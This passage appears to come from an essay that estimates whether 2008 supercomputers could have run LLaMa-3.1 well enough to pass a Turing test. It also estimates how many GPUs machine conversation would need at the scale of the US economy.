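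These figures also leave out some help that the smaller models got from a larger one. Meta used LLaMa-3.1-405B to improve its smaller models in their later training. If a small model passed partly because of what it learned from the large one, the total would have to include the computing used to train the large one, at least for the first developer to create such a model.

### What a long adversarial test would need

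The 2008 Blue Gene could also have run LLaMa fast enough for a longer interview of two hours. If a judge asked ninety questions in that time, and each question and answer together took 100 tokens, the total would be 9,000 tokens, well within the 128,000 that LLaMa can process at once. This would require about 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which would take the Blue Gene 100 seconds at full speed, or 17 minutes at a tenth of full speed.

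But no one has shown that LLaMa or any other model would pass such an interview. *The Collective Turing Test* found some preliminary evidence that people detect longer machine-written discussions more easily. The model that eventually passes may be much larger than LLaMa, or smaller and better trained.

A model that passes the long test may also be a reasoning model. If LLaMa generated 1,000 hidden tokens of reasoning before it replied, the Blue Gene would need 11 seconds per answer at full speed, which is fine for a conversation, but nearly two minutes at a tenth of that speed. ASCI Red would need ten minutes at best. Until a model passes the long test and someone publishes its size and how it was trained, we can't say which old computers could have run it, let alone created it.

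### One machine and a whole economy

A computer that passed the Turing test in 2008 would have been a remarkable demonstration, but it could have replaced very few people. A person speaks at about three tokens a second. The Blue Gene, running LLaMa at a tenth of its speed, could have produced about nine tokens a second, enough for three people talking at once. The partnership behind the computer centre was worth $100 million.

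The 500 fastest supercomputers of June 2008 could together have kept up about 480 such conversations at a tenth of their speed. This would have left no computing time for weather forecasts, nuclear physics or their other work. Nobody could have transformed an economy with 480 machines that conversed like humans.

On the same assumptions, a single server with eight H100s can hold about 330 conversations at once, because it uses each fetch of the parameters for many conversations. Giving each of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States a machine counterpart that talks continuously would take about 490,000 of these servers, or nearly four million GPUs. That is about 240 times as many as Meta used to train LLaMa, but companies now buy GPUs in the millions.

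Even four million GPUs would provide conversation only at LLaMA's level, and most jobs require more than conversation. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for every 20 it shows a customer needs about fifty times as much computing for the same visible output.
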